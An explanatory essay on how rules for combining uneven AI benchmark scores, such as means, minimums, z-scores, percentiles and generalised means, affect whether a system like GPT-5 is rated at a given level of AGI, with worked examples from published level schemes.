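# Rules for turning uneven AI abilities into a single level of generality

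## Uneven abilities and the steps from scores to a level

An aggregation rule is a procedure for combining a list of scores into a single number or level. Universities use one to turn course marks into a class of degree, and anyone who assigns an AI system a level of generality needs one too. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly an AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people can. Several published schemes divide progress toward AGI into levels with names such as Emerging or Competent. A system about equally good at everything would be easy to place on such a scale, but today's systems are far above most people at some tasks and below them at others, so their level depends heavily on how a scheme combines high and low scores.

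In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) graded OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten domains, which are groups of related tasks that share a score. They set full marks at the proficiency of a well-educated adult. The table gives each score as a percentage of full marks and its distance from a pass mark of 50, invented for this example.

| Domain | GPT-5's score | Distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
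| General knowledge | 90 | +40 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | +50 |
| Mathematics | 100 | +50 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 | +20 |
| Working memory | 40 | −10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | −50 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | −10 |
| Vision | 40 | −10 |
| Hearing | 60 | +10 |
| Speed | 30 | −20 |

Whether GPT-5 passes depends on how the ten scores in the table are combined. With a pass mark of 50, it passes if judged by its mean score, which is 57. It fails if judged by its weakest domain, where it scores 0, and would fail at any other pass mark above zero. Its median score is 50, equal to the pass mark. Five of the ten domains reach 50, which is half of them but not most.

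This is a 2025 model, and many others have overtaken it: Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page, kept by a research group that tracks model performance, ranks it 71st of 242. It serves as the example because its whole profile is public. Hendrycks and colleagues had added no newer model to the project's website by August 2026. (An earlier version of their paper put the total at 58%, the figure that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes.)

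### What makes a profile jagged

A system's profile is the list of its scores, one for each task or domain. People in the field call a profile "jagged" when its highs and lows differ markedly from the human pattern. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) cites an earlier paper in tracing the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A related phrase, the "jagged technological frontier", comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI help substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar.

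Jaggedness is defined by comparison with people, which is why Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call it "inherently anthropocentric". Humans are uneven too, they point out, and a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human population would count as smooth. Most adults can pick out a friend in a crowd but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. This doesn't make them jagged, because human performance on each task is the baseline. A pocket calculator is jagged by this measure because it is far better than people at multiplication and far worse at recognizing a friend, but people would be jagged if calculators set the baseline.

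The same paper proposes a way to put a number on this. For each task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the average score μ of the human baseline (the group of people chosen for the comparison), and divide by the standard deviation σ of that group's scores:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The result is how many human standard deviations the model stands above or below the average person in the group. The paper clips values beyond a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of the model's own *z*-scores:

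*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² )

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* the mean of the *z*-scores. A model that is better than people by the same margin everywhere has an index of 0, and so does one that is worse by the same margin everywhere.

The paper's worked example uses only two tests and is meant to illustrate the method. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives *z* = 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives *z* = −1.02. The mean is 0.49, so the model was above the human average overall but behind most people on the puzzles. Its jaggedness index is 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro improved a little at mathematics and a great deal at the puzzles, so its mean rose to 1.38 and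 its index fell to 0.91. Level and jaggedness are separate quantities, so readers can't tell from a rise in the mean alone whether the weak spots have closed.

The ten GPT-5 scores show the model's weaknesses better than its strengths. Full marks in mathematics mean that GPT-5 solved the problems expected of a well-educated adult, but the scale does not measure how far its ability extends beyond that level.

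Newer models are still uneven, but in a different way. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it almost AGI and reports that its gaps are no longer simple errors. He asked the model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 as an engaging website, and it did research and coding that he thinks would have taken people months. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify the problem until Mollick pointed it out. Such a weakness is hard to score, which is a problem for any scheme that needs a number for every domain.

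### Levels in place of a single date

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. No test for AGI is generally accepted. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published the same month, the journalist George Musser explained that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. He took no side on the date.

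More evidence about the systems may not settle this. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and five families of definition. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It did not hold under three others, including those to which DeepMind's levels and the ten-domain test belong, and it could not be judged under the economic family because evidence on labour was lacking. One person did the scoring, so the exact tally deserves some caution. But the verdict depended on the definition, much as the result in the GPT-5 table depends on the use of averages or minimums.

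One response is to describe the path to AGI as a series of levels rather than define one endpoint, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". They follow the example of the standard levels for self-driving cars, which gave people a shared vocabulary for policy and progress. They want each level to have its own tests and list of risks. Rival definitions of AGI can then be matched to different levels. The 2023 argument that language models were already AGI describes the Emerging level, while the definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fits Exceptional better.

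| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | none |
| 1 | Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | better than all humans |

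"Skilled" means that the comparison leaves out people who lack the skill altogether. For example, a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The human baseline therefore changes from unskilled people at level 1 to skilled adults at levels 2 to 4 and everyone at level 5.

These rows describe depth, or how well a system does a given task. The scheme treats breadth, the range of tasks on which a system reaches that depth, as a separate dimension. A chess program, for example, can be Superhuman but narrow. To call a system a "Competent AGI", someone has to decide how much of the range must meet the Competent standard, and they face the same decision at Expert and every level above it. Using several levels instead of a single threshold therefore makes the aggregation rule more important, if anything.

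### The four steps

Every scheme that ends in a level takes four steps, whether or not anyone writes them down:

1. Choose the tasks, and group them into domains if there are many.
2. Put the scores on one scale.
3. Combine them.
4. Cut the result into levels.

Statisticians who rank countries on innovation or competitiveness have long experience with most of this list. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) has chapters on selecting variables, normalising them, and weighting and aggregation. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* covers the same steps, followed by checking and presenting the index. It has no step for dividing the index into named grades, which AI levels require. The effect of that division depends on the choices made in all the earlier steps.

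How abilities are grouped into domains affects the overall result. Merging GPT-5's two long-term memory domains, storage at 0 and retrieval at 40, into a single domain at 20 would leave nine domains and raise the mean from 57 to 61 and the minimum from 0 to 20, with no change in the model. Each domain score also combines narrower scores. GPT-5's 60 for hearing, for example, includes full marks for recognising speech and zero for rhythm.

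The choice of scale matters because scoring half of full marks is not the same as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Placing GPT-5 in DeepMind's table requires knowing how skilled adults score on the same tasks, which the ten percentages do not show.

The way a scheme combines scores determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. According to the Commission's guide, index-builders should consider whether a surplus in one indicator may make up for a deficit in another, a property called compensation. The mean allows full compensation. In the GPT-5 table, the five domains above 50 exceed it by a total of 170 points, and the five below it fall short by a total of 100. The net surplus of 70, spread across ten domains, raises the mean from 50 to 57. The surplus in mathematics alone cancels the whole deficit in memory storage. The minimum allows no compensation, because raising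 the other scores doesn't change the weakest one.

Compensation is reasonable if the strength can do the work of the missing ability, but a total score does not show whether it can. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own total. They describe a system that scores 90% overall with 0% for memory storage, which under their weighting means full marks in the other nine domains, and say that it would suffer from a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. This is sound advice for readers with time to study ten scores, but it does not settle which level to award.

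A depth cut-off is the score a system must reach to pass a task. Coverage is the share of tasks it passes, and a breadth threshold is the coverage it needs to earn the level. Many informal definitions contain both a depth cut-off and a breadth threshold without naming them. Mollick uses "AGI" for an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. The first "most" is a depth cut-off, and the second is a breadth threshold. With a depth cut-off of 50, GPT-5's coverage is 50%, so it earns the level if the breadth threshold is "at least half" but not if it is "more than half".

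### Grading before or after combining

Some schemes combine results across abilities before grading them, and others grade first. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the domain scores, then compare the total with 100%, the score they call AGI. Morris and colleagues grade performance on different tasks before giving an overall level. In September 2023, they judged the leading chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most others, and so rated them Emerging overall.

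The order can change the level even when nothing else does. Take four invented grades for the GPT-5 profile: 0 for scores below 25, 1 from 25, 2 from 50 and 3 from 75. Combining first gives a mean of 57, which earns a 2. Grading first gives three domains a 3, two a 2, four a 1 and one a 0. The mean of those grades is 1.7, and a scheme that awards a 2 only to systems that fully reach it would give GPT-5 a 1. (Rounding to the nearest grade would restore the 2, but that is a further decision somebody has to make.)

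The gap arises because converting a score to a grade loses how far the score was above the bottom of its band. GPT-5's score of 100 in mathematics becomes a 3, as a score of 75 would. Replacing each of the ten scores with the lowest score that earns the same grade reduces their mean from 57 to 42.5, which is below the minimum for a 2.

Grading first can also be the more lenient order. A system might score 55 in six domains and 20 in the other four. If the scheme averages the scores first, the system gets 41 and fails a pass mark of 50. If the scheme grades each domain first and requires passes in more than half, the system passes with six out of ten, because that rule ignores how far each score is above or below the pass mark.

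For some rules, it makes no difference whether scores are graded before or after they are combined. The grade of the weakest score is always the weakest of the grades, so a scheme that uses the minimum can do either first. The same is true of the mean at the top of a capped scale, where an average of 100% requires 100% in every domain because no score can go higher to make up for a lower one. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100%, so at that threshold their average is exactly as strict as the minimum. Below it, the two rules can give very different results, and GPT-5 scores 57% by the average and 0% by the minimum.

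## Putting different tasks on a common scale

GPT-5's ten scores were easy to average because Hendrycks and colleagues had marked every domain out of the same total. Most test results don't share a total. In the two tests described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 points out of 15 in a mathematics competition and 41% on a set of visual puzzles. Anyone combining these scores must first decide how many puzzle points a mathematics point is worth, and the answer depends on which of the usual scales they choose.

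### Four scales

| Scale | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of full marks | 88 | 41 | 64.5 |
| Human-normalised score (human average = 100) | 212 | 64 | 138 |
| Percentile among people | about 97 | about 16 | about 57 |
| Standard deviations from the human mean | +1.99 | −1.02 | +0.49 |

The human averages and spreads behind the table come from Morris and colleagues' paper on jaggedness. They estimated the percentiles in the last row by assuming that human scores follow a bell curve.

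The percentage of full marks is attractive mainly because it needs no data about people. But it depends on how hard the test's writers made the questions, so 88% in a competition for gifted students is not the same achievement as 88% in a spelling test.

A human-normalised score is the system's score divided by a human score, times 100. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that play games, reports one set of results this way, with the median human at 100. On this scale, a score of zero is supposed to mean no ability. But on a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that guesses at random gets about 25%. If people average 90%, the program's human-normalised score is about 28. Subtracting the guessing score from both numbers before dividing gives the program a score of 0.

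The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. For each level of a game, the scorer divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the ratio. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The Foundation also caps the score for a level, because an AI that stumbled on a 2-action shortcut where people need 20 would otherwise swamp the average. (Its text puts the cap at 115%. The formula printed beside it applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but *VISTA*, which used the official scorer, gives a formula with the cap after squaring.)

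Squaring the ratios favours uneven systems. Suppose one AI has ratios of 1.0 and 0.2 on two levels and another has 0.6 on both. Both have a mean ratio of 0.6, but after squaring, the uneven AI averages 52% and the even one 36%.

A percentile is the share of a human sample that the system outperforms. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose this scale for Google DeepMind's planned tests of ten cognitive faculties. A percentile means the same thing on every task, but it needs much more human data than an average does, and equal gains in score raise it by unequal amounts. On a bell curve, a system that climbs from the average to one standard deviation above it overtakes 34% of people. The next standard deviation adds another 14%, and the one after that only 2%. Once a system has passed the best person in the sample, its percentile can't rise further.

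### The clipped z-score

Counting standard deviations keeps the distances that percentiles squeeze, at the price of letting one extreme score dominate. With the limit *C* that Morris and colleagues set in both directions, the *z*-score becomes:

*z*′ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The other symbols mean what they did in the unclipped formula. With a limit of 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's +1.99 and −1.02 do not change. No model could reach +3 on either test, because a perfect score would give +2.50 on AIME and +1.57 on ARC-AGI-1.

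Clipping matters more when scores have no ceiling. Suppose people average 50 on a task with a standard deviation of 10, and standardized scores are clipped at +3. A system that scores 80 and one that scores 800 both get +3, so the tenfold difference doesn't appear in the profile.

The lower limit can hide the difference between making occasional errors and being unable to do a task at all. On an easy task, people might average 98% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A system that gets 92% of the items right is then 3 standard deviations below the mean, and one that gets every item wrong is 49 below, but both enter the profile as −3.

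Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a level of human performance, such as the 99th percentile (2.3 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve) or the 99.9th (3.1). In their own example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME, or +2.29, and a ceiling of 2 would have cut its gain over the older model from 0.30 to 0.01.

Another problem with the −1.02 is that the human standard deviation behind it, 22.8, measures how much success rates vary between puzzles rather than between people, so it can't show where a model would stand among people. The human figures come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which had more than 900 online workers attempt the 400 puzzles, with about ten people per puzzle.

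The study's results for individuals suggest that a model that solves 41% of the puzzles would not rank in the bottom 16% of people. Each person was assigned only five puzzles, and 16.7% of participants solved none of those they tried. The model did better than all of them, and presumably better than those who solved one in five. But five puzzles are too few to measure anyone's ability well, so these results don't give a reliable percentile either.

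### Which people to compare with

Three of the four scales need a human baseline, and the published schemes choose different ones. The Levels of AGI scheme of Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) uses skilled adults, with a different group for each task. Burnell and colleagues want one sample for all tasks, made up of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are otherwise representative of the population. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult and rule out the pooled knowledge of all such people as a standard.

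The difference is largest for skills that few people have. Suppose 5 of 100 sampled adults can read Finnish, and a system translates Finnish better than 2 of them and better than the 95 who can't read it. The system outperforms 97% of the whole sample, but among skilled adults it is at the 40th percentile, below the Competent level, which starts at the 50th. The difference would be smaller for abilities that everyone has to some degree, such as memory or attention, which make up most of what Burnell and colleagues plan to test.

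Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI systems against a well-educated adult, which is a single standard rather than a sample of people. Assessors can check whether a system does what such a person could do, but they cannot calculate a percentile or *z*-score because a single standard has no spread.

A model scores lower when its baseline is a group of experts. The AIME average of 6.24 already comes from a selected group, because students must reach a qualifying threshold to enter, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that adults in general averaged 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and that national finalists averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.2 would then be +3 after clipping against the adults, but only +0.8 against the finalists. Averaged with the −1.02 for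 puzzles, these give +0.99 and −0.11, so the same answers would put the model above the human average with the first baseline and below it with the second.

The example compares the model with competition qualifiers in mathematics and with online workers on puzzles. Each baseline is reasonable by itself, but a profile that combines them does not compare the model with any one group of people.

A model's human-normalised score also depends on how human performance is measured. LeGris and colleagues allowed people three attempts at each puzzle. Average success was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three, so a model that solves 41% of the puzzles has a human-normalised score of 86, 68 or 64, respectively. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one participant found the solution, and measured against that collective result the model scores 41.

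For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation has ten members of the public try each game. Its baseline for each level is the middle performer among those who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if the number of finishers is even. Because the ranking leaves out people who didn't finish, 100% represents the performance of a typical finisher rather than a typical person.

### How rescaling reverses a ranking

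Changing the scale can change which model ranks first, even when the people and the rule stay the same. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Task 1, raw | Task 2, raw | Mean | Task 1, percentile | Task 2, percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 99 | 30 | 64.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 58 | 64 | 97 | 60 | 78.5 |

Averaged over the two tasks, model A is 1 point ahead of model B on raw scores but 14 points behind on percentiles. Few people score above 70 on the first task, so A's 20-point lead there equals only 2 percentile points. Many people score between 40 and 58 on the second task, so B's 18-point lead there equals 30 percentile points.

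The reversal is possible only because each model leads on one task. If B were at least as good on both tasks and better on one, it would have the higher mean on any scale that gives higher numbers to better results. But closely matched models often lead on different tasks, and their rankings are the ones people argue about.

### Rules that survive a change of units

Some rules are unaffected by some changes of scale. This mattered to computer engineers when they compared machines by dividing each benchmark result by that of a reference machine. *How not to lie with statistics*, by Fleming and Wallace (1986), argues that the arithmetic mean of such normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores) avoids them.

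Suppose that in an hour, system A can complete 40 forms or 10 short translations, and system B can complete 20 forms or 25 translations. A group of translators can complete 10 forms or 50 translations, and a group of clerks can complete 40 forms or 10 translations.

| Baseline | A's ratios | B's ratios | Arithmetic means (A, B) | Geometric means (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 4.0 and 0.2 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 2.10, 1.25 | 0.89, 1.00 |
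| Clerks | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 1.00, 1.50 | 1.00, 1.12 |

The arithmetic mean ranks A first under one baseline and B first under the other, while the geometric mean puts B 12% ahead under both. The geometric mean gives the same result because changing the baseline multiplies every system's first score by some number *r*₁ and every second score by *r*₂. This multiplies every geometric mean by the same number, √(*r*₁*r*₂), so the systems' order and the ratios between their means don't change.

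The geometric mean is the only reasonable rule that remains meaningful when every score has its own freely chosen unit. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) shows that if changing these units only rescales the output, a continuous rule must have the form *a* · *x*₁^*c*₁ · … · *x*ₙ^*c*ₙ. Treating all tasks alike makes the exponents equal. If the rule must also return the common score when all scores are equal, such as 60 when every score is 60, then *a* is 1 and each exponent is 1/*n*, which gives the geometric mean.

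This protection covers only multiplication, so subtracting a guessing score or converting to percentiles can still reorder the systems. A stable ranking can also be wrong for a given job. An office with 40 forms and 10 translations to complete would wait 2 hours for A and 2.4 hours for B, even though B has the higher geometric mean.

### Rules for ordered grades

Levels such as Emerging and Expert carry less information than scores. They have an order, but nothing fixes the distance between them, and numbering them 1, 2, 3 is only a convenience. Marichal and Mesiar show that the choice of numbers can change which of two profiles has the higher average. Suppose one profile has the grades 3 and 5, and another has 1 and 8. The second has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. If the grades are renumbered in the same order, so that 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7 while 1 and 8 stay the same, the first profile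 has the higher mean, 5.5 against 4.5.

Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, states exactly which rules escape this. Take a rule *F* that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which task earned which grade.
- It is nondecreasing, so raising a grade never lowers the result.
- It respects renumbering: *F*(φ(*x*₁), …, φ(*x*ₙ)) = φ(*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) for every renumbering φ that keeps the order.

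Then *F* must sort the grades from lowest to highest and return the one at some fixed position *k*. The minimum is position 1, the maximum is position *n*, and the median is the middle position when *n* is odd. A rule that awards the highest level reached on at least eight of ten tasks also has this form, since it returns the third-lowest grade.

The result must be one of the grades in the profile. Suppose it were a value that no task had received. We could then renumber the scale so that this value changed but every grade in the profile stayed the same. Under the third condition, the result would have to change, but it couldn't, because the inputs would be the same as before. The other two conditions determine the result's position among the grades.

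Dropping a condition allows other rules, but they have drawbacks. For example, using the most common grade still works when the grades are renumbered, but raising some tasks' grades can lower the result. If five tasks are graded 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, the most common grade is 3, but it falls to 1 if two of the 3s improve to 4 and 5.

If scores are treated only as ranks, they can't be averaged, so an even number of scores may have no single median. GPT-5's median of 50 across ten scores, for example, is the average of 40 and 60. Without averaging, one of those two scores has to be chosen as the median, and the choice determines whether GPT-5 meets a pass mark of 50.

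All this assumes that a given grade means the same on every task. Marichal and Mesiar report that if each task has its own grades, with nothing to link a 3 in mathematics to a 3 in vision, the result can depend on only one of the tasks, a dictatorship much like the one in Arrow's theorem about voting. Even taking the minimum fails, because it requires knowing which of two grades on different tasks is lower. A shared human baseline provides the link, because "better than half of skilled adults" means the same in mathematics and in vision.

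The arithmetic mean is valid when the scores share an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. Averaging *z*-scores assumes such a scale by treating one standard deviation in mathematics as equal to one in puzzle-solving. This is a value judgement that cannot be derived from human data.

### Near-copies and hidden weights

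A plain average gives every entry in the list the same weight, so whoever draws up the list also sets the weights. Replacing one of *n* domains with *k* near-copies of itself raises that domain's share of the total weight from 1/*n* to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1).

Hendrycks and colleagues divide mathematics into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 has full marks in all five. Listing these as separate domains would raise mathematics' share of the total score from 10% to 36% and GPT-5's mean from 57 to 69. Long-term memory storage has three parts, and GPT-5 scored 0 in each. Listing those separately instead would lower the mean to 47.5, below the pass mark of 50 used earlier. Their list already gives memory three times the weight of mathematics, since three of its ten equally weighted domains are kinds of memory.

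The usual remedy is to average the near-copies first and count the result once, as Hendrycks and colleagues do within each domain. Someone still has to decide which tasks are near-copies. Correlations between scores are an imperfect guide, because newer models tend to be better at everything, so even unrelated abilities can rise together.

The choice of scale also affects how much each task counts. Dividing by the human standard deviation gives more weight to tasks on which people score alike. A lead of 10 points is worth 2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 5 points, but only half of one if it is 20. Dividing by the human average gives more weight to tasks that people find hard. In the table of four scales, a percentage point on AIME adds about one and a half times as much to the human-normalised mean as a point on ARC-AGI-1. Using *z*-scores weights the two tests almost equally,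 because both have standard deviations close to 23 percentage points.

Counting the same test result twice doesn't change the minimum score, but adding similar tests can lower it, because each is another chance of an unlucky result. If a system has a 10% chance of falling below the required standard on any one test of an ability, five independent tests raise the chance of at least one failure to 41%.

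## Averages, from arithmetic to harmonic

### How ten domains add up to 57%

GPT-5's 57% is an average of ten domain scores, which are themselves weighted averages. Hendrycks and colleagues took the domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of statistical work on test scores. Each domain carries 10 of the 100 marks, divided in fixed amounts among its narrower parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 marks for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (picking up an unstated sorting rule from feedback). GPT-5 earned half the marks for induction, none for adaptation and all the rest, for a total of 7 out of 10, which appears as 70 in its profile.

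| Domain (10 marks each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
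| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing supply 19 of the 30 marks gained between the two models. Three domains didn't move at all.

The paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so people grade by hand, and its authors accept that different graders may reach different totals. The authors weight the domains equally "to prioritize breadth" and to cover the major areas of cognition, but they concede that other weights could be reasonable. Modest changes to the weights have little effect on the total. Doubling the weight of mathematics would raise GPT-5's score to 61, and doubling the weight of memory storage would lower it to 52.

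The weights within each domain matter about as much. GPT-5 gets 60 for hearing largely because speech recognition carries 4 of the 10 marks, while rhythm and musical judgement carry 1 each. If the parts of every domain counted equally, its hearing score would drop to 33 and its total to 53. GPT-4's total would drop only from 27 to 26.

No reasonable choice of weights fixes the problem with adding scores together. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, but their total falls by only 10 points when one component is completely defective. Their amnesic system would still score 90%, even though its users would have to explain the context again in every interaction.

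### One formula for many averages

A stricter rule doesn't have to abandon averaging. The generalised mean is a family of averages with a single exponent, *p*:

*M*ₚ = ( (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*p* )^(1/*p*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score in domain *i* and *n* is the number of domains. The recipe is to raise every score to the power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and then undo the power. Lowering *p* gives low scores more influence. A system with scores of 90 and 10 shows how much:

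| Exponent *p* | Name | Mean of 90 and 10 | Value of a point on the 10, in points on the 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 50 | 1 |
| 0 | geometric | 30 | 9 |
| −1 | harmonic | 18 | 81 |
| −∞ | minimum | 10 | no number is enough |

At *p* = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, but its result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, so *p* = 0 is defined as the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the weakest score.

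The last column shows the exchange rate between the two scores, which is how many points on the high score make up for one point on the low score. For small changes, this rate is (high score / low score)^(1−*p*). Under the arithmetic mean, it is one to one. Larger drops in the low score can be even harder to make up. Under the harmonic mean, if a system's weak score fell from 10 to 9, no score on its strong ability could bring its mean back to 18.

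Under the geometric mean, equal percentage gains count equally, so raising one ability's score from 10 to 11 helps exactly as much as raising another's from 90 to 99.

In 2010, the United Nations switched its Human Development Index from the arithmetic mean of a country's health, education and income scores to the geometric mean. A country with scores of 90, 90 and 30 would have scored 70 under the old rule and gets 62 under the new one. The two rules give the same result when a country's three scores are equal.

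### How far should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Each of the three averages is the right one to use for some question about work. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks that need only its strong ability and 10% of tasks that need only its weak one. If its tasks are split evenly between the two kinds, it completes 50% of them, which is the arithmetic mean of the two rates.

Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time at one ability and 10% at another. If every task needs both abilities and the two fail independently, the system completes 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of tasks. Ranking systems by this product gives the same order as ranking them by its square root, the geometric mean, which here is 30%. The harmonic mean suits speeds. A system that processes 90 forms an hour but only 10 letters an hour averages 18 items an hour when it has equal numbers of each.

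How far strength in one ability should compensate for weakness in another depends partly on how tasks draw on abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that complex tasks rarely use one domain alone. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and advanced mathematics takes reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge. This favours an exponent below 1.

But the same paper describes strengths that do compensate for weaknesses. Programmers load an entire codebase into a model's context, which is a form of working memory, because the model can't store it long term. Developers attach search tools to models that recall facts unreliably. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and criticizes them. Long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

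That objection is fair when the task lasts for weeks, but weak when the task fits into the context, since the user then gets the work done either way. Compensation seems real but partial, and its extent varies by task. An exponent between the extremes therefore seems sensible, though the evidence doesn't support a particular value.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, argues more forcefully against compensation, on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. Some of the support for this view comes from psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and weak working memory or slow processing can limit a person's reasoning.

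The first of these findings has little relevance here because it shows that abilities are correlated in people, which doesn't establish how to grade a system that is strong in some abilities and weak in others. Intelligence tests for people generally add up scores from different parts, much as the AGI score does. The finding about working memory is more relevant because it describes a bottleneck, but limiting someone's reasoning is much less severe than eliminating it.

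### Averaging over the averages

Rather than settle on one exponent, Fourati takes the generalised mean at every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ *M*ₚ d*p*, with *p* running from −1 to 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve", the curve being the score plotted against *p*. A system with equal scores everywhere has a flat curve, so its AUC equals its arithmetic mean. An uneven system's curve slopes down to the left. These are the published results:

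| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The GPT-5 row uses the earlier total of 58. Recomputed from the current profile, which totals 57, the AUC is about 23.

The integral replaces the choice of a single exponent with a choice of range, which also affects the score. For the current GPT-5 profile, the average is about 45 for *p* between 0 and 1 and about 1 for *p* between −1 and 0. The AUC of 23 is the midpoint of the two. If the range ran from −3 to 1, GPT-5 would score about 12.

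Fourati stops at −1 because, with very low exponents, the score rises only when the weakest domain improves. This is a good reason not to go lower, but when a profile contains a zero, the score already behaves this way across most of the range below *p* = 0.

The amnesic system lacks one ability out of ten and has no other fault. Its arithmetic mean is 90, but its AUC, calculated in the same way as the published figures, is about 38, so the missing ability removes more than half the score. Whether this penalty is too harsh depends on how many tasks need that ability, which the ten scores don't measure.

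### What to put in place of a zero

The geometric mean multiplies all the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with a very small positive number. GPT-5 scores 0 on memory storage, so the size of this number affects these two means more than most of its real scores do.

| Number used for GPT-5's zero | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
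|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 37 |
| 1 | 39 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 15 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 0.00001 |

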